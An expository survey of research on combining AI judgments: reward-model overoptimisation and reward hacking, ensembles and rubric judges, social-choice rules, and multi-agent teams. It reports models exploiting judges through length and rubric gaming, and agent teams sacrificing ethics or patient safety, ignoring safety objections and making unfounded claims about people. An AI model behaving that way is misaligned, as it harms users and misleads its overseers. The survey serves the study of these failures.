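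Most debate experiments assign one side the wrong answer, so a judge who trusts a random debater is right half the time. A real user faces a model that is usually right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people in that position in *Confirmation bias*. In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions with help from a version of GPT-4. The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before talking to it.

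Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, people checked the model's long answers by researching them online, and some received guidance from the model on how to do this. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. This is consistent with *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. An expert who has seen a model get 40 answers right is likely to check the next one less carefully.

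Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which people working with a language model did better than either alone. On factual exam questions, people who talked to the model for more than one turn were less likely to be right. Much of the benefit may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and otherwise accepting what the model said. That strategy stops helping once people no longer know things that the model doesn't.

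Persuasive models could make this bias worse. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. The AI systems were more persuasive than even world championship debaters who had chosen their topics and prepared in advance, and they raised more than three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

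These experiments measured persuasion, not whether people could tell true claims from false ones, and nobody argued the other side. They are strong evidence against relying on a lone adviser. They don't show that debate fails, because both debaters would be equally persuasive and the outcome would depend on whether the truth gives one of them an advantage. The AI seemed to do better than human experts because it supplied more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. This suggests that limiting length is sensible with human judges too, as it was with the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments.

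As models improve, a judge has to become more careful about overruling them. Suppose a judge catches 60% of a model's wrong answers but also rejects 10% of its right ones, on questions with two options. If the model is right 75% of the time, the judge raises accuracy to 82.5%, but if the model is right 95% of the time, the same judge lowers accuracy to 88.5%. To break even with the better model, the judge would have to reject no more than about 3% of its right answers.

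## Can a model be trained on the combined scores without learning to exploit them?

A judge's mistakes do more damage when developers train a model on the judge's scores, because training makes high-scoring outputs more common, including those the judge scored too highly. The solver in Kenton and colleagues' maths experiment went wrong in this way without a critic.

Reward models fitted to human comparisons have the same weakness. Suppose people usually preferred longer answers because they were more complete, and the reward model learned to reward length. Training would first produce more complete answers, then padded ones. *Overoptimisation*, a form of *reward hacking*, is the stage at which the score keeps rising while true quality falls. Combining several reward models or judges usually delays it, but can't prevent it if they all overrate the same bad outputs.

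### How quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They treated its scores as the truth, trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, and then optimised outputs against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-N, it followed the formula

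$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}},$$

where $d$ measures how far selection has moved from the model's usual outputs. The number $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ how soon it turns down. The peak comes at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, so doubling $\beta$ halves both the distance to the peak and its height.

The fall in quality means that some bad outputs get scores that are far too high, and that optimisation finds them. Random error would not explain it. If each score were the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance as the quality, half of any increase in the score would be a real improvement, so quality would keep rising with the score.

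Gao and colleagues' reward models of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a much larger gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 600 to 10,000 comparisons brings about half the improvement of going from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward models, growth with $\log M$ fitted about equally well, so the evidence that growth is slow is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. Their theory also implies that optimisation should stop earlier when comparisons are few.

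An expert with 50 labels therefore can't expect to train a useful reward model from them alone. The scores will have to come from existing reward models or AI judges, and the expert can use the labels to check those scores.

### Three ways to combine reward models

Several reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starts will mostly give similar scores to outputs like those that people compared. Their scores differ more on unfamiliar outputs, where there is little human data. These differences give some warning of unreliable scores without any new labels.

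Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for combining the scores $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The first is their mean, $\bar r$. The second is the minimum. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

$$\bar r - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2.$$

With three reward models and $\lambda=0.3$, the rules can choose three different outputs:

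| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus 0.3 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 3 | **7** | 3 | 4.6 |
| B | 7, 7, 4 | 6 | 4 | **5.4** |
| C | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | **5** | 5.0 |

The mean makes a bad choice if the third reward model has correctly detected a serious flaw in A, but the other two rules reject the best output if that model is wrong. All three rules would choose a fourth output that scored 8, 8 and 8, however bad it was.

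The scores also need a common zero point. Comparisons show only how much better one answer is than another to the same prompt, so a reward model could score every answer 10 points lower and fit the data equally well. Its score would then always be the lowest, and taking the minimum across models would ignore the others. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by training each reward model to keep the sum of the two scores in a comparison close to zero.

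### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues treated a gold reward model's scores as the truth and flipped 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N selection, taking the mean of five reward models still led to overoptimisation, but taking the minimum or penalising variance did not, even with 12,500 outputs to choose from. In reinforcement learning, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for drifting from the original model stopped it. A single reward model needed a drift penalty 20 times larger, which made the final model noticeably worse.

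The test may have favoured ensembles because its label errors were random. If people consistently overrate long answers, every reward model trained on their comparisons can learn to do the same.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each result. All 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two with different pretraining scored the same 16 outputs, they ranked different ones highest more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining agreed more often, and overestimated the quality of each other's top choices.

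Ensembles worked better when their reward models had different pretraining. On a summarisation task, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. The figure was 87.3% for five reward models that shared their pretraining, and 90% for five that did not. The rule for combining the scores mattered little, and the mean was usually the best or close to it.

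Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. Training a chatbot to be helpful raised the share of answers containing lists from about 8% in the human data to roughly 50%. Training a summarization model for quality doubled the length of its summaries, and training it for factual accuracy made it leave out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models score borderline cases differently but can all make the same mistake on outputs far from anything in the human data. Training moves outputs away from that data.

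### Merging reward models into one

Running five reward models costs five times as much as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the weights themselves, the numbers inside each network that training adjusts. If $\phi_i$ stands for all the weights of reward model $i$, the merged model has weights

$$\phi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\phi_i.$$

Averaging the weights of two networks would normally produce nonsense, since the networks can store the same skill in different places. It works for reward models that start from the same pretrained model because their weights stay close enough to each other.

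Merging also seems to filter out some bad labels. In a simplified model of the method, averaging scores preserves a fifth of the influence of a pattern that only a fifth of the runs learn, while averaging weights preserves only a twenty-fifth. Both preserve the full influence of a pattern that every run learns. In an experiment with 25% of labels flipped, the merged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels and did better on unfamiliar summaries.

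A language model trained on a merged reward model beat one trained on a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, according to the AI judge that had also labelled the training data. Quality still fell as training continued. Merging ten reward models instead of six delayed the fall but did not raise the peak.

The method requires all the reward models to share their pretraining, so it can't use the varied pretraining that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues. It also preserves any bias that every run learns, such as a preference for longer answers. Other researchers have reduced the computing resources needed by giving one network several scoring heads, or by training only small add-ons to a shared network. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which the add-ons worked better against reward hacking.

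### Training on AI judges and written criteria

More recent work often replaces the reward model with an AI judge and a *rubric*, a list of written criteria for each task. This needs few or no human comparisons, but the judge can still make mistakes that training exploits. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as

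$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \varepsilon,$$

where $B$ is the combined effect of the judge's biases, such as favouring length or flattery, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. Reward hacking happens when training raises $B$ instead of true quality. Averaging several judges reduces $\varepsilon$, but not the part of $B$ that they share.

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested pairs of judges as the source of reward. They trained a small Qwen model to answer medical questions and compared the results on HealthBench, a medical test that also uses rubrics. When the two judges strongly disagreed about an output, one method gave it the average reward of the other answers to the same question, so that training neither encouraged nor discouraged it. Another method gave more weight to a judge whose probabilities were concentrated on one rating.

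| Source of reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.257 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean, ignoring disagreements | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, mean, ignoring disagreements | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence, ignoring disagreements | 0.364 |

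The plain mean did worse than the better of its two judges. Ignoring disagreements helped in two cases, but in the third it left the mean of DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini below either judge alone, which is harder to explain. Scores also rose and fell when Liu and colleagues varied the threshold for the Gemini and DeepSeek pair. On 1,000 of the test questions, ignoring 2% of outputs lowered the score from 0.314 to 0.273, while ignoring 5% raised it to 0.330.

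Such swings suggest that some of the differences come from luck in individual training runs. On science questions, where the researchers trained each version five times, the best pair scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which was not a significant difference. The evidence that two judges are better than one well-chosen judge is therefore weak. Liu and colleagues also warn that ignoring disagreements could discard cases where only one judge correctly flags a safety problem.

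Judges can also share a preference for long answers. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97% of answers reached the 4,000-character limit, up from 4% before. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, a length penalty kept answers short without lowering the score, but this worked because the researchers knew which bias to look for.

### Catching exploitation during training

A separate set of judges can show whether a model is exploiting the judge that supplies its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI judge supplied the reward while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the same outputs. The check counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed, which is the minimum rule applied to yes-or-no verdicts. A growing gap between the training judge's score and the three-judge score indicates that the model is exploiting the training judge.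 *Rubric Dropout* (2026) runs a similar check every 20 training steps with one stronger judge, and also counts how many criteria the training judge accepts but the stronger one rejects.

Neither check can find a bias that the training judge and the checking judges share. Both also depend on the rubric, and *RubricArmor* (2026), summarizing recent findings, reports that a model can learn to satisfy every criterion while its answers get worse overall. *RubricArmor* tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. Rubric Dropout instead leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list.

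If people have already identified a shared bias, a few examples may be enough to reduce it. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs of good and deceptively high-scoring answers, covering 13 kinds of reward hacking, and found that the models failed severely on some of them. It then used a small set of these pairs to find the directions in a reward model's internal activity associated with hacking, and removed their influence on the score. This made the models more robust without retraining, but someone first has to collect examples of the bias.

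Human labels are the best protection against biases that nobody has identified yet. The expert with 50 labels could compare outputs from an earlier and a later stage of training without knowing which is which. If the later version lost at least 33 of the 50 comparisons, the result would be unlikely to be due to chance, and training should go back to the earlier stage. The test could easily miss a smaller decline, so it makes sense to stop training well before the combined score reaches its maximum.

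### When people really disagree

So far, we have treated every disagreement as a sign of error, but people also disagree because they want different things. Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer to a medical question and 40% prefer a gentle one. A reward model can represent this split accurately by giving the blunt answer a slightly higher score. A model trained hard to maximise that score will still give everyone the blunt answer, including the 40% who prefer the gentle one.

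The rules for combining reward models also take on a different meaning when the scores come from people. In the example with outputs A, B and C, taking the minimum protects whoever likes the output least, while under the mean, two enthusiastic people can outweigh an unhappy third. The variance penalty favours outputs that nobody feels strongly about.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes an ensemble that preserves the split in people's preferences. Its members have weights that add up to 1. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for any two answers, the members that score the first higher have a total weight $\hat p$ equal to the share $p^*$ of people who prefer it. The calibration error is the average of $(\hat p-p^*)^2$ over pairs of answers.

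On the 60–40 question, a single reward function can rank only one answer higher, so its error is at least $0.4^2=0.16$. Two members that rank different answers higher, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, have a combined error of zero. Developers can train a separate language model on each member, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

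The researchers build the ensemble by training one reward model on the shares of people who preferred each answer, training the next on the remaining error, and then adjusting all the weights. They don't need to know who gave which judgement. The number of members needed for an error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. On four datasets, two to four members were enough to achieve a lower error than any single reward function could.

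That comparison somewhat overstates the ensemble's advantage, because it assumes a single reward function fully supports one answer. An ordinary reward model can also give the blunt answer a 60% probability of being preferred. The ensemble's advantage comes later, when training a separate model on each member keeps both kinds of answer available.

Pairwise calibration also needs several people to judge each pair, so a small labelling budget covers few pairs. With four people per pair, fifty judgements cover only 12 pairs. If the true split on a pair is 60–40, the share among four people will typically be off by about 24 percentage points by chance.

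A more basic problem is that the shares don't show why people disagreed. If 40% of people misread the question, a calibrated ensemble gives that mistake 40% of the weight. Asking the same people again would help tell errors from preferences, since careless errors should often change while real preferences mostly stay the same. For questions of fact, an expert's answer is a better target than the shares.

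The members don't necessarily correspond to real groups of people either, because many mixtures of opinion produce the same shares. Halpern and colleagues also prove that removing the members furthest from the general population worsens calibration by only a limited amount. This would exclude some extreme views, but someone has to decide how far from the population a member can be.

### Choosing the rule openly

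Any reward model trained on several people's judgements combines their preferences by some rule, even if nobody chose it deliberately. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose the rule explicitly, using *social choice theory*, the study of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions.

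Their example has 23 people ranking three answers. Four people rank them A, B, C; four A, C, B; nine B, C, A; four C, A, B; and two C, B, A. Three well-known rules give three different winners:

| Rule | Winner | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count: two points for first place, one for second | C | C gets 25 points, B 24 and A 20 |
| Instant runoff: remove the answer with the fewest first places, then recount | A | After C drops out, A beats B by 12 to 11 |
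| Ranked pairs: compare answers two at a time, ignoring the narrowest result if they form a cycle | B | B beats C and C beats A; the rule ignores A's 12–11 win over B |

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet three conditions at once, unless it always follows one person's ranking. The conditions are that the rule always produces a consistent ranking, ranks one option above another when everyone does, and ranks any two options solely by how people rank those two.

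Conitzer and colleagues point out that some standard forms of RLHF implicitly use the Borda count. This rule is sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. If the pool also contains a slightly worse copy of B, 60 people rank the answers A, B, copy, and 40 rank them B, copy, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, A gets 120 points and B gets 140, so adding the copy makes B win. Repeated runs of one model could easily produce such copies.

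People may also exaggerate their ratings to influence the result. If one person would honestly rate an answer 3 and two others rate it 6, the mean is 5. The first person can lower the mean to 4 by rating the answer 0 instead. The median is 6 either way, so exaggerating doesn't change it. But the median would also be 6 if the first person sincerely found the answer unacceptable, so the median resists manipulation by ignoring how strongly a minority objects.

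Conitzer and colleagues suggest having several people rank each set of answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training the reward model. If developers keep the individual rankings, they can apply another rule to them and see which answers would change.

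## Does letting the models work together help, and can such teams be steered?

So far, the models in a pool have mostly worked separately, and an aggregator has combined their outputs afterwards. Models can also read one another's answers and revise their own, or divide a task into parts. Their outputs then depend on each other, so their agreement may represent even fewer independent votes than usual. Mistakes can also arise in the messages and handovers between models, which gives a person with 50 labels more to check.

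### Discussion compared with a vote

Suppose five models answer a question, read each other's reasoning and answer again. A fair test of whether the discussion helped compares the group's final answer with a plain vote over the five first answers. Showing that the group is right more often than a single model isn't enough, because the vote might have done just as well.

In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Hyeong Kyu Choi, Xiaojin Zhu and Sharon Li compared discussion with voting alone on seven language benchmarks. They found that voting alone accounted for most of the gain that earlier work had credited to discussion. They also proved that in a simplified model, where agents update their beliefs after seeing each other's answers, discussion doesn't change the average probability of being right.

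A small example shows why. Suppose three of five models give the right answer, A, and two give B. In each round, every model adopts the current answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. On average the share saying A stays at 60%, so the group eventually settles on A 60% of the time and on B 40% of the time. A vote before the discussion would have chosen A every time. Discussion improves on the vote only if models are clearly more likely to move towards right answers than wrong ones, for example because a correct argument is easy to recognise. (Debate before a judge is a different method, since someone outside the discussion decides.)

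### Dividing the work

Agents that use tools can also share out a task, which a vote can't do. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, compared teams with single agents while keeping the prompts, tools and computing budgets the same. They tested 260 configurations, combining nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. An earlier preprint, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), gives the results for each benchmark. These are the average success rates on five of them:

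| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with a coordinator | Agents in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |

On the sixth, a set of command-line tasks, one agent succeeded 34% of the time and a team with a coordinator 28%.

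Teams did well on financial analysis because the work divides naturally. One agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations, and the coordinator combines what they found. Crafting an object in Minecraft takes about three steps, and each depends on the one before. A team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, although a single agent could do both almost instantly. Discussion took 26 turns on average, compared with 7 for a single agent, so each turn had to be much shorter to fit the same budget.

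These results don't settle whether discussion beats a vote, because the separate agents' outputs were joined together without one. Agents in discussion succeeded 47.7% of the time overall, compared with 46.6% for one agent and 37.0% for separate agents. Most of these figures match an average over the first four benchmarks, not all six.

Other evidence suggests that dividing work is still hard for agents. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when two of them shared a job, according to Diyi Yang, senior author of the research described in Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gave groups of 10 to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Agents running two older models edited the same files, then abandoned many of their changes because of conflicts. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview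 avoided conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of its changes accepted. Assigning roles, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference, and all the games were bad.

### Predicting whether a team will help

Kim and colleagues found that the most reliable predictor of whether a team would help was how well a single agent did on the same task. Above a success rate of about 45%, adding agents was unlikely to improve the result. This threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

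$$0.040 - 0.236\,z,$$

where $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which the single agent's score exceeds the average. The effect is zero at $z=0.17$, which corresponds to about 45%.

In 15 of 16 validation cases (94%), the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help. The fitted model also picked the best way to organise the work in 87% of held-out configurations. But it explained only 37% of the variation in success rates, or 41% with a different measure of model ability. The researchers describe the threshold as a practical rule for choosing between one agent and a team, not a universal law. They warn that the model can't reliably predict success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task.

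The evidence for the exact threshold is weaker than it appears from these figures. The result that held up under every statistical check was that teams score higher on tasks where a single agent also scores higher, which doesn't show that teams stop helping above 45%. The number 0.236, which determines the threshold, was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for all the data coming from only six benchmarks.

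Chance could also produce part of the pattern. The validation cases used only 20 tasks each, so an agent that really succeeds half the time would typically score about 11 percentage points above or below 50%. If it scored 35% by bad luck, the rule would recommend a team, and the team would probably score higher even if it was no better than the agent.

Still, the practical advice is sensible. Someone with 50 labels can first use 20 of them to test a single agent, and consider a team only if that agent often fails and the task has parts that different agents can do separately.

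### When each member holds different facts

The case for discussion is strongest when no member has enough information to answer alone. Psychologists study this situation with *hidden-profile* tasks, in which the facts everyone shares point to a wrong answer and the facts that would correct it are spread across the group. In an example from *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026), four agents choose where to evacuate people.

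All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and lies beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one more fact:

- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

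The first two facts mean the bridge will probably flood, and the last two mean the tunnel is probably blocked. North Hill is the right choice because people can still reach it by road. A vote without discussion would almost certainly fail, since each agent sees good reasons to choose one of the other towns. Adding agents with the same shared facts wouldn't help.

The researchers built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. Before discussion, the models were right 8% to 22% of the time. After discussion, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent that had all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, gaining 45 points to reach 67.1%, but this was still 31 points below its score when one agent had all the facts. The failures persisted with different prompts and longer discussions, and larger groups did worse.

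The agents could use the missing facts once someone mentioned them. But they weren't told that other agents might have different facts, and they tended to settle on an answer based on the shared facts without asking. Human groups have the same problem. On three of the tasks, people were right 38.5% of the time after discussion and 60.4% of the time when everyone had all the facts.

HiddenBench consists of tasks where the shared facts are misleading, so it doesn't show how often ordinary teams fail. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and HiddenBench includes only those on which GPT-4.1 agents usually failed with partial information and usually succeeded with all of it.

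More capable models may be overcoming this problem. In Anthropic's version, groups of four agents discussed two options and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other Claude models. Four agents voting at random would give the better option at least three votes 31% of the time, so most models did about as well as chance or worse. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

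Telling agents to take a lone dissenter more seriously would help a group find hidden facts, but it would also make lies more effective. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent had to make decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. When all the facts fit into one model's input, it is safer to collect them there and let that model decide.

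### Copies that make the same choices

Copies of one model often make the same decision even when there are many alternatives. When Anthropic started 30 agents on one game project at the same time, 18 of them gave their first branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, the researchers asked each agent in a group to create something impressive, and more than half built one of two kinds of program. Although the agents could talk to each other, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

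This matters more when agents share a limited resource. In one test, agents managing job queues all decided to check for free capacity many times a second. They made 2.4 million requests in one run, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Each agent's choice would have been fairly harmless if the others had chosen differently.

A little randomness can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents that had to share out capacity for eight jobs. Groups using the OpenAI model Sol completed 6.0 jobs on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, but giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. Across all groups, agents requested the most popular option about equally often whether their numbers were different or the same, so the different numbers helped by making members of the same group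 choose differently. Groups using a Gemini model gained even more, going from 5.04 jobs to 7.25. Claude Haiku agents, however, made the same choice every time, whatever numbers they had.

Large groups seem more useful when the work divides into many independent searches. Anthropic had 45 agents look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could coordinate and review each other's findings on a shared forum, and another agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, the units of text that models process. Agents that searched separately, each in an assigned part of the code, found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens.

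The comparison was unequal because the separate agents could search only the core of each project, while about half of the coordinated group's findings came from outside the core. Within the core code, the two methods found flaws at a similar cost. The coordinated group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents had found, so running both kinds of search may be better than choosing one.

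### Well-behaved agents in badly behaved teams

A team can also behave worse than its members would alone. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 12 tasks where business goals conflict with ethical ones. In ten, a simulated consultancy wrote a proposal to meet a client's goal, such as raising a bank's profits. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases where US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, a software team built a news recommender or a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

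With Claude Opus 4.1, teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. In the consulting tasks, teams scored 0.55 higher on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, which raised their ethics scores, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap. An AI judge graded the proposals, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of them without knowing which came from teams. Their ethics ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents' proposals and 0.38 for teams' proposals.

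The transcripts suggest two reasons. When a manager divided up the work, agents with narrow tasks such as financial projections tended not to consider ethics at all. Agents with broader roles did raise concerns, but other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to hear the objection. In the software teams, reviewers often ran only the existing tests before approving the work.

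The ethics gap depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed the same for the news recommender. GPT models showed no overall gap, though one of them had low ethics scores even when it worked alone.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer Claude models. In its sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The instructions called for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. The budget was enough to treat only 14 patients, so even a perfect program would have to miss half the cases or overspend. The researchers wanted to see which goal each system would sacrifice.

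Single agents tended to protect patients, but teams of one manager and eight programmers caught fewer cases. The drop was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6 and about 5 with Opus 4.1, which are less capable models. On the news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between single agents and teams, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or even in a team on another task, therefore reveals little about how a team will behave on a new task.

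### Which remedies worked

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Each programmer was responsible for one part of the program, and nobody was clearly responsible for whether the whole program was safe. They tried several ways of changing this:

| Change to the team | Effect on safety |
|---|---|
| Reviewers check each part, with or without a focus on safety | No reliable improvement |
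| A group chat for all nine agents | Partial improvement in the sepsis task with two models |
| Every programmer is responsible for safety | No reliable improvement |
| Programmers report safety concerns to the manager | No reliable improvement |
| The manager writes a document setting out the safety requirements | Modest, inconsistent improvement |
| One programmer is the safety lead and may change any file | Large improvement with most models in the sepsis task, less consistent for the recommender |
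| A safety lead and a safety document | About as safe as a single agent in nearly all cases |

Making one agent responsible often worked, provided it had the authority to fix other agents' work, whereas making every agent responsible did not. Combining a lead with a document fell clearly short only with Opus 4.6 on the news recommender, where a gap of 8 points remained. The researchers also compared these teams with a single agent whose prompt emphasised safety, so the remedies were not just reminders to be careful.

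To test the explanation, an AI model read the transcripts and recorded whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average. Among runs that matched on these three behaviours, the gap was about 4 points, so the behaviours account for 84% of it. They also account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit but only 6% of the document's. The document seems to have worked by making each programmer more cautious.

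This is good evidence but not proof, because runs in which agents tested the program may have differed in other ways. The model that labelled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced what it labelled as noticing harm, although it had to support each label with a quotation. For the news recommender, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap in only one of the five models.

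### Agents that work for different people

The agents in these teams had a common employer. In Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, each agent worked for a different person, and all of them needed the same limited resource. The study covered 77 scenarios in four settings and compared such teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. Teams had worse group outcomes in every setting. These are the results for Claude Opus 5, as a percentage of the best possible outcome:

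| Shared resource | Coordinator | Team | What helped the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead agent told to rank jobs by value |
| A clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Clear rules for booking urgent patients |
| Time to merge code before a release | 92% | 81% | Telling agents the order of priority |

In the fourth setting, agents placed group orders and bookings, and one user had a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the team did.

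The causes varied. With the shared computing budget, many agents never did anything, and this got worse as teams grew. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. At the clinic, teams often failed for reasons other than missing information. In 57% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient with scattered information in time, the agent handling the case had all the urgent facts. Opus 5 teams even succeeded more often when their agents couldn't message each other (81.0%) than when they could (69.5%).

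With group orders, the problem was timing. The special request reached the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had read it before ordering in only 47% to 67%. Reruns of failed Opus 5 cases succeeded 45.5% of the time with no changes, 47.4% when only a lead could place the order, and 73.1% when the software prevented any agent from ordering until it had read its messages. A lead is therefore not a general solution, and a simple software rule worked better here.

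At the clinic, instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. This shows that much of the gap came from unclear priorities, but not that a team is better, because the coordinator had no such instructions. Choosing a more capable model may not be enough to make agents help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative* tested eight models in a setting where agents lost nothing by helping and were instructed to help, and found that capability did not predict cooperation.

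### Checking a team with few labels

The finished result is usually the best place to start for someone who can inspect only a little of a team's work. Each programmer's part of the sepsis program could pass inspection even if the whole program sends sick patients home. An expert could run the finished program on ten patients known to have sepsis. A program that catches half of all cases would miss at least two of them 99% of the time, while one that catches 95% would do so only 9% of the time. Ten well-chosen labels can therefore expose a failure as large as the ones Srinivasan and colleagues found.

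Approvals from other agents are poor evidence, since reviewers in both studies of software teams often missed the problem. The agents' messages can also be misleading. In the group-ordering experiment, according to an AI judge, agents made at least one unfounded claim about a person in more than half of the Claude teams' runs.

A person can also check the team's safety requirements before the work begins. These fit on a page, take only minutes to check, and affect every agent on the team. In the experiments, the manager agent wrote this page, so we don't yet know how much a human check would add. It would also make sense to let agents send objections straight to the person, since the agents who raised concerns in Shen and colleagues' teams often lost their influence over the final proposal.

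Before agents discuss a question, the software should save each agent's answer and the facts behind it. After the discussion, five agents that agree may all be repeating the first one's mistake. The saved answers show where the agents originally disagreed, and an expert's labels are most likely to correct something in those places. The saved facts show whether the group overlooked anything that only one agent had.

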